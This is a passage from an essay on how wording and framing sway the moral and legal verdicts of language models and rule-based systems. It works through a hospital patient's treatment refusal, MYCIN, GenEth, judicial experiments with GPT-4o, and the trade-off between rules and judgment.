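Unlike the other repairs, averaging does not weaken the link between the facts and the answer, since each question still contains all the facts. Sauter and Schirmer's experiment offers some support for this, because changes to the dilemmas still shifted most models' answers after averaging over several forms of the question. But averaging cancels only the variations included in the set, so it cannot remove a frame that every version shares, such as a narrator's omission of an awkward fact.

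It is also more useful to researchers than to ordinary users, because someone with a quarrel to settle asks once, in one wording. A company could have a model generate the opposite question, answer both and report when the answers conflict, at about twice the cost. But the generated question would have to mean exactly the opposite, and the rewritten forum posts showed how easily a rewrite changes more than intended.

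### Deciding which influences are errors

All these methods require someone to decide which differences in the verdict are mistakes. In *How AI Can AID Bioethics* (2021), Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Joshua August Skorburg propose building that decision into the training target. They suggest that a system should predict the judgments people would make if ignorance, confusion and bias did not mislead them, instead of the judgments they actually make. Such a system would have to leave out framing effects, among other distortions. Sinnott-Armstrong's argument against trusting moral intuitions rested on these effects.

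Their example is deciding which patient should receive a scarce kidney. Researchers would first ask people which features of the patients should and should not affect the decision. They would then have the same people choose between pairs of patients, and fit a model that estimates how much each feature influenced the choices. Next they would correct the model for mistakes, for instance by supplying facts that people lacked or by removing the influence of a feature that people had said should not count. Finally, they would combine the corrected models of many individuals into a group judgment.

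They therefore leave the decision largely to the people whose judgments the system learns. If participants say that race should not affect who gets a kidney but their choices depend on it, that dependence is an error by their own standards. Engineers can keep the system from repeating such errors without imposing a moral theory.

This works best when the unwanted influence is a separate feature of the case. A model can set the weight of race to zero and still compare the patients' ages and chances of survival. The influence of wording can't be removed this way, because every case has to be described in some words. Almost everyone would agree that the choice between "saved" and "killed" shouldn't decide whether Carl makes the noises. That agreement implies that at least one of two conflicting verdicts is mistaken, but it doesn't show which one. Showing people both versions and letting them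 settle on a single answer might help, although encouraging philosophers to consider other descriptions of a case did not reduce the effect of framing on their judgments.

People's statements about what should matter may also depend on wording. Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal's participants judged the same act differently when asked whether someone "should" do it than when asked whether it was permissible, and answers about which features "should" count could be just as sensitive to wording. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg offer an untested target for training. Researchers do not appear to have trained a system on judgments corrected in this way and compared its verdicts across frames, familiar or new. Whether the correction would also remove influences that ought to remain depends on how well people can identify those influences in advance.

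Dentella and colleagues doubt that removing biases is a purely technical matter. They say that developers can reduce social biases by balancing the training data, but that cognitive biases pervade language and correcting them requires first choosing what should replace them. Because people's mental shortcuts often succeed, they consider keeping the biases that work well in the world. One can count how often a shortcut gives the right answer in forecasts or medical diagnoses, but deciding that it worked well for a moral verdict already requires a view about which outcomes are good.

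The participants' own standards can settle whether to remove one of the Llama chat model's two habits, but not the other. Nobody thinks that advice should depend on whether the question contains "leave" or "stay" when the choice is the same, so removing the tendency to answer "no" needs no moral argument. People disagree about the preference for inaction. Some regard it as a bias, and a system corrected by their standards would drop it. Others regard it as respect for the distinction between doing harm and allowing it, and a system corrected by their standards would keep some of it.

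## How rule-following systems compare

Repairing a learned system means deciding which influences on its verdicts are errors, often after training has built them in. The designer of a rule-following system makes that decision in advance, because a fact that no rule mentions can't affect the verdict. This should protect the system against framing, which may lead a learned system to change its verdict when only the wording has changed. But a rule-following system may also keep its verdict when a fact missing from its rules should change it.

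The protection also depends on whether a person or the system interprets the case. A conventional program applies its rules to facts that someone has already put into a standard form, but a language model with written rules works from the story itself, so the wording can influence it directly.

### One refusal of treatment, told in two ways

Imagine a program that advises hospital staff whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try once more to change the patient's mind. The program recommends trying again if the treatment would raise the patient's chance of living five years by at least 20 percentage points and the refusal is less than fully autonomous. A refusal is fully autonomous if the patient understood the choice and nobody pressured her. Otherwise, the program recommends accepting the refusal.

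A member of staff receives one of these two accounts of a patient called Ruth:

- The surgeon explained the operation to Ruth. Seven in ten patients who have it live another five years, compared with three in ten who don't. She decided against it, saying that she could not spend three months recovering.
- The surgeon explained the operation to Ruth. Three in ten patients who have it die within five years, compared with seven in ten who don't. She turned it down, complaining that she could not spend three months recovering.

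The program can't read either account, so the member of staff has to fill in a form. The entries might look like this.

| Entry | After the first account | After the second account |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in the chance of living five years | 40 points | 40 points |
| Fully autonomous refusal? | Yes | No |
| The program's advice | Accept the refusal | Try again |

Describing the outcome in terms of deaths instead of survival makes no difference here, because survival rises from 30% to 70% and deaths fall from 70% to 30%, a difference of 40 points either way. This kind of rewording strongly influenced people in the disease problem, and a form that requires a number removes that effect.

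The other entry requires judgment. "Decided" suggests a settled choice, while "complaining" suggests someone too upset to take in the explanation. A staff member who picks up that hint enters "no", and the program then applies its rule correctly and gives the opposite advice. The framing now affects how staff fill in the form rather than how the program reaches its verdict. This is harder to notice, because the hospital's records would show two patients with different facts.

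A better question for the form would be whether Ruth can explain in her own words what is likely to happen with and without the operation. Neither account contains the answer, so someone would have to ask her, and her reply would not depend on who gave the account. Designers can reduce framing effects by replacing judgments with checks like this, but probably not in every case, because whether a frightened patient has really understood her situation will often remain a matter of opinion.

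The rule can also prevent some of the errors from changing the advice. Suppose the wording changes the entry about autonomy for 10% of patients, and only half of all patients would gain 20 points or more from treatment. For the other half, the program recommends accepting the refusal whatever the entry. If the changes in the entry are unrelated to how much patients would gain, the wording therefore changes the advice for only 5% of patients. The program adds no random variation, since the same form always produces the same advice.

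### A fact the rule has no place for

Now suppose a nurse learns why Ruth could not spend three months recovering. Her husband has dementia, and she thinks nobody else can look after him. A hospital service could, but Ruth doesn't know about it. Almost anyone would go back and tell her. But she understood the operation and nobody pressured her, so the correct entry is still "yes" and the program still recommends accepting her refusal.

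The nurse could get the sensible advice by entering "no", but then the entry would no longer mean what the designer intended. The designer could instead add a question about whether the hospital can remove the patient's reason for refusing. That would handle Ruth's case, but not that of the next patient, who wants to delay the decision until her daughter arrives tomorrow.

John McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, calls such programs "brittle", meaning that they are hard to extend beyond what their designers had in mind and usually don't recognise their own limits. His main example is MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on treating meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. Doctors answered its questions with single words or standard phrases, so no free description of a patient reached its rules. When doctors used it as intended, it scored better than medical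 students, interns and practising physicians, and about as well as specialists.

If a doctor told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die of cholera long before that. MYCIN's rules connected bacteria, symptoms and tests with antibiotics, and had no way to represent death. When a doctor entered a bacterium that it did not have on file, MYCIN displayed "unrecognized response". That was a safer failure, because the doctor could see that something was wrong.

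Ruth's husband falls into a similar gap. In the lecture's *Common Sense Knowledge* section, McCarthy argues that a program that has to cooperate with people must be able to represent their beliefs, wishes and intentions. A more advanced MYCIN, for example, might need to know that a patient won't take a foul-tasting medicine unless someone convinces him he needs it.

McCarthy points out that the chess programs of his day had no common sense, and he thought it unclear whether MYCIN needed any, because the doctor was supposed to supply it. Chess is an especially easy case because the program needs only the board position and a few details about earlier moves, so nobody has to turn a story into facts first.

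Formal rules need not be brittle either. In ordinary deduction, adding a fact never removes a conclusion, whereas people often withdraw conclusions when they learn more. In McCarthy's example in *Common Sense Reasoning*, someone plans to ask him for a lift because he has a car, drops the idea on hearing that the car is being repaired, and takes it up again on learning that it will be ready in half an hour. McCarthy and other researchers had developed formal methods for such reasoning. These methods let a designer add exceptions to a rule, and exceptions to those exceptions, without rewriting what is already there, though someone still has to think of the exceptions.

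In another example from the lecture, a customer orders a birdcage and the builder delivers one without a top. A judge would let the customer refuse to pay. But if the builder includes a top and the customer objects that his bird is a penguin and doesn't need one, the customer loses unless he mentioned the penguin when he ordered. People leave out what is normal and expect others to mention what isn't. Someone filling in Ruth's form relies on the same convention, and assumes that if her home life isn't mentioned, there is nothing to know about it. A narrator's omission therefore distorts a rule system's output as easily as it distorts the output of a chat model given one side of a quarrel.

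### Principles drawn from ethicists' verdicts

Instead of inventing the rules alone, a designer can use a program that infers a rule from cases that ethicists have decided, as Anderson and Anderson (2014) describe in *GenEth*. GenEth learns from human moral judgments, as Delphi does, but it receives numbers instead of text and produces a rule that people can read.

GenEth represents each action as a list of whole numbers, one for each duty. A number is positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. In the main example, a car must decide whether to take control from its driver. The duties, in order, are to prevent collisions, stay in lane, respect the driver's autonomy, keep to the speed limit and prevent immediate harm to people. In one case, the driver keeps drifting in and out of the lane on a clear road. Taking control scores (1, 1, −1, 0, 0) and leaving the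 driver in control scores (1, −1, 1, 0, 0). The ethicist prefers taking control, so GenEth subtracts the second list from the first and stores the case as (0, 2, −2, 0, 0). This means that taking control is two points better on staying in lane and two points worse on autonomy.

GenEth begins with a rule that accepts every preference, including the reverse of each one the ethicist gave. It then raises the minimum difference required on each duty until the rule accepts all the ethicist's preferences and none of the reverses. If one set of minimums can't do this, it adds an alternative set. From six driving cases, it concluded that one action is preferable to another if at least one of these statements is true of it:

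- It is at least one point better on staying in lane.
- It is at least one point better on preventing collisions.
- It is at least one point better on preventing harm.
- It is at least one point better on the speed limit and at most one point worse on preventing harm.
- It is at most one point worse on each of four duties: staying in lane, autonomy, the speed limit and preventing harm.

This calculation does not use the descriptions of the cases. If an ethicist gives opposite verdicts on two cases with identical numbers, GenEth detects a contradiction. The ethicist must then withdraw one verdict or find a difference between the cases, such as a missing duty or a need for a finer scale. A classifier trained on the same two verdicts would instead learn to give each answer half the time.

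This could expose a framing effect. An ethicist who accepted Ruth's refusal after the first account and challenged it after the second would have to explain why. But the ethicist could also resolve the contradiction by giving Ruth a lower score for autonomy in the second account. GenEth's training cases would then record the influence of the word "complaining" as a fact about Ruth.

The six-case rule can also produce contradictory rankings in situations the cases don't cover. Suppose a driver leaves the lane to avoid a pedestrian, and taking control would steer the car back toward the pedestrian. Taking control is two points better on staying in lane, so the lane condition makes it preferable. Leaving the driver in control is two points better on preventing harm, so the harm condition makes that preferable. The rule therefore ranks each action above the other. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge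 that six cases can't cover all of assisted driving and expect more cases to refine the rule. Adding this case would force GenEth to narrow the lane condition, but someone would have to think of the case first.

GenEth's developers evaluated it by putting 28 questions from four areas to five ethicists, whose answers matched its verdicts 123 times out of 140, or about 88%. That figure is inflated because about 60% of the questions were cases that GenEth had learned from, and one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with it every time. The other four agreed on 95 of 112 answers, or about 85%. Still, a majority of the ethicists agreed with GenEth on each question. Disagreement was most common over whether a health worker should accept a patient's refusal or try again to change the patient's mind, which is the choice in Ruth's case.

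Anderson and Anderson believed they could raise the agreement by rewording the questions to make the ethical features clearer. The ethicists judged from descriptions, while GenEth used numbers, so an ethicist who disagreed may have rejected the rule or read the facts differently. Clearer wording could remove misreadings, but it could also steer the ethicists toward GenEth's answer. Only a test with several wordings of each question could show which had happened.

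### Language models as judges

A language model can read about Ruth's husband even if no designer has added a field for him to a form. But when it has rules to follow, it also needs to ignore the story's tone. The best evidence on this comes from law, where the rules are written down and judges are supposed to disregard many things that might sway them.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that earlier researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. Its four versions varied in how sympathetically they portrayed the defendant and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges much more than precedent did. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, as law students had done in the same experiment.

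Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges. Their blog post *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), which they had Claude draft and then lightly edited, describes some of the prompts. They asked GPT-4o to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and they told it to consider sympathy. Its answers sometimes mentioned the sympathetic details but always dismissed them as legally irrelevant. The post attributes this to the model's architecture, but the evidence doesn't establish that, because training on judicial opinions, or the later training that turned the model into a chatbot, could have the same result.

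The experiment tests something slightly different from framing, because a sympathetic portrait adds facts about the defendant that the law excludes. It is good evidence that GPT-4o could disregard an excluded fact in this one appeal. The evidence about people is weaker, because if each judge decided one version, only 15 or 16 judges saw each portrait. Near an even split, the difference between two groups of that size has a standard error of about 18 percentage points. The findings on judges also first appeared in the 2010s, according to the *Washington Post* column reproduced in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, so the case, and even the result, could have been in GPT-4o's training data.

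A model whose judgments are unaffected by sympathy can still be affected by wording. GPT-4o, for example, was among the models that showed a yes-no bias in Cheung and colleagues' everyday dilemmas.

University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* summarises an April 2026 lecture in which Posner described a second experiment. Human judges and AI models had to decide which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. The judges were inconsistent and sometimes made factual or legal mistakes, while the models applied the rules with complete consistency and no mistakes. This is the strongest evidence that language models follow rules well, but the problem had a correct legal answer, and many moral questions don't have one that everyone accepts.

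Posner doubts that such consistency makes a good judge. He observed that law students are also rigid and asked his audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?" He thinks models learn the "official story" of law from published opinions, which leave out much of what influences judges. A defender of the models could reply that a judge who favours a likeable war criminal is making the kind of error that legal rules exist to prevent.

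Posner and Saran leave open whether GPT-4o was the better or the worse judge, and say the answer may depend less on progress in AI than on old disputes about the nature of law. The experiment could not settle this because it had no independent standard for the right outcome. It therefore doesn't show whether sympathy for the defendant should affect the judgment, like the news about Ruth's husband, or should have no effect, like the word "complaining" in her case.

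### When the rule itself needs reading

Someone has to decide what the words in a written rule cover. In 2024, the US appeals court judge Kevin Newsom described asking a chatbot whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Kieffaber (2025) calls this the law's equivalent of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. The comparison leaves out that people can reasonably disagree about whether a trampoline is landscaping, whereas the rules of chess leave almost no doubt about whether a move is legal.

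*Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) reports that some lawyers consider language models already "good enough" for judges to think seriously about using them to help interpret texts in real cases. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) tested this view by varying the format of the question, and found that models sometimes reached very different conclusions about how a legal text applied. The models' judgments also correlated only weakly to moderately with people's, which matters because courts often want to know how an ordinary speaker would understand a text.

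This finding may be compatible with the perfect consistency that Posner reported, despite the apparent conflict. A model can apply a rule consistently within each form of question but differently from one form to another. To find out whether the rule or the form of the question determines the verdict, an experimenter has to vary both the facts and the form in the same study.

This instability weakens a common argument for using models in court. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, criticise the idea that models can provide empirical evidence of what a legal text means and so leave less room for a judge's own preferences. If a question's format can change the answer, a judge who chooses the format may be choosing the result, perhaps unknowingly. Coan and Surden (2025) likewise describe the neutrality of the models' legal analysis as only "seeming".

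The choice of model can affect the advice more than the question does. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* summarises an experiment in which five AI systems made 158,388 decisions about whether to break a contract. In each case, a better opportunity had come up, and the person breaking the contract could compensate the other side in full. When the person asking was not a lawyer, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so only 3.9% of the time. Newer models have since replaced both. Both would have had low flip rates, since each gave almost the same advice throughout, but their advice was nearly opposite. A rule that fixes the compensation does not settle whether someone ought to keep a promise, and the models evidently answered that question differently.

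Rules can also shape a model during training instead of appearing in the prompt. In Constitutional AI, a model uses written principles to criticise and revise its answers, and training then favours the answers that fit the principles better. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun suggest that surface cues may trigger such principles without the model working out what the sentence means. One of their dilemmas is whether a hospital may override a patient's refusal of treatment. A model trained to respect patients' choices might, for example, react to the word "override" in the same way whether the proposal is that the hospital should or should not do so.

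Elkins and Chun present this as a hypothesis. They found that negating a proposal could reverse models' verdicts, but they asked models for opinions about what other people should do, and they state that they did not test whether models comply with instructions. Researchers could test the hypothesis directly by giving models the same pairs of questions with and without a written principle and checking whether the principle narrows the gap between the answers.

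Simpler instructions, such as Hwang and colleagues' advice to rely on core values, helped some models much more than others. But these instructions only told the models what to focus on. A rule that specifies the verdict for given facts might work better because it leaves less to the model's judgment.

### Arguments for rules, for judgment and for a mixture

Anthropic compares rules with judgment in the constitution it published for its Claude models in 2026. It says clear rules are more transparent and predictable, make violations easier to identify, don't require trusting the good sense of whoever follows them, and make it harder to manipulate a model into behaving badly. But it also says that rules often fail to anticipate a situation, and that following them rigidly can then defeat their purpose. Anthropic generally prefers to cultivate good judgment, and reserves absolute prohibitions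 for a short list of extremely harmful acts.

It also states that rules make more sense when errors would have severe consequences, when a model's judgment may not be reliable enough, or when a lack of firm commitments would give people a reason to manipulate it. Framing experiments are relevant to the last two conditions. If replacing "leave" with "stay" reverses a model's advice about the same choice, its judgment in that kind of case is not reliable, and anyone who discovers which wording works can exploit it. By these criteria, a high flip rate is an argument for rules. Cases like Ruth's favor judgment, because no rule-writer had foreseen the decisive fact.

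The argument for explicit rules is much older than AI. Coan and Surden trace the hope for clearer and more predictable law back at least to Jeremy Bentham, and describe its ultimate goal as limiting or eliminating judges' subjectivity. Predictable rules let people know in advance how an official will treat them. They also make two patients in the same position more likely to receive the same treatment, whoever describes their cases.

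Anderson and Anderson add that an explicit principle lets a machine justify its actions. An engineer can trace a decision to the condition of the principle that led to it, and trace that condition to the ethicists' cases it came from. Anderson and Anderson would also keep machines out of decisions on which ethicists disagree. They expect agreement to be common in the areas where machines are likely to work, because people agree more readily on how machines should treat them than on how they should treat one another.

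Restricting machines in this way partly answers the objection about brittleness, since a narrow task has fewer surprises. But choosing an antibiotic was a narrow task too, and it still included patients with cholera. The restriction also rules out most of the quarrels and dilemmas that people now bring to chat models. And even when ethicists agree, wording may have influenced them, since philosophers are susceptible to framing too.

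Jiang and colleagues argue for combining rules with learning from people's moral judgments. They consider hand-written rules "astonishingly brittle" when applied to the variety of real situations, and they concede that a model trained only on crowdworkers' judgments will absorb the prejudices those workers share. They base their approach on the work of the philosopher John Rawls, who in 1951 proposed a procedure for discovering people's underlying moral principles from their judgments of many cases. He later argued that principles of justice should also be used to correct those judgments, so that each is revised in light of the other. Delphi learns from people's judgments but does not use principles to correct them.

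Whether combining rules with a learned model would reduce framing effects depends on how they are combined. In one arrangement, the model gives a verdict and the rules can override it. A rule against genocide would have corrected Delphi's approval of genocide that creates jobs. But this arrangement would not help in the many everyday cases where the rules allow either verdict and the wording determines which one the model gives.

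In another arrangement, a language model reads the story and fills in the form, and a conventional program applies the rule. Suppose the rule needs three facts, and rewording the story has an independent 5% chance of changing the model's entry for each one. At least one entry would then change in about 14% of cases (1 − 0.95³). Not every change would alter the verdict, but this system could easily be less stable than a model that gave the verdict directly.

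The program's real advantage is that people could see where the error came from. Anyone who compared Ruth's two forms would see that the autonomy entry had changed, and could ask why. The designer could also have the model list facts that fit none of the entries, such as a husband who needs care, and refer those cases to a person. That would make the program less brittle without making the outcome depend on the story's tone, if the model identified the right facts.

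### What a direct comparison would need

No published study appears to have given the same reworded cases to people, a hand-coded program, a learned classifier and a language model with written rules. *The Paradox of Robustness* makes part of this comparison, using emotional stories in decisions governed by rules. The agreement rates for GenEth and Delphi can't substitute for such a study, because the two systems were evaluated on different cases by different judges and neither rate measures sensitivity to wording.

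A fair test would combine rewordings with new facts that clearly call for a different verdict, in line with Haas and colleagues' advice. Some of these facts should be unfamiliar to the rule-writers, or the rules would look better than they are. The test of the hand-coded program would also have to include the people who fill in its forms. If the experimenters used the same coded facts for both wordings, the program would pass the framing test automatically.

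Which system is better would then depend on how common each kind of difficulty is. Suppose that rewording changes 10% of a learned system's verdicts, which by Demaree-Cotton's reasoning about people means errors in 5% of cases. Suppose also that a rule system is unaffected by wording but never accounts for unforeseen facts that should reverse its verdict, while the learned system always does. If the two are otherwise equally accurate, the rule system makes fewer errors as long as such facts arise in less than 5% of cases. That seems plausible for reminding patients to take their medication and much less plausible for family quarrels, but researchers have not measured the frequency in either.
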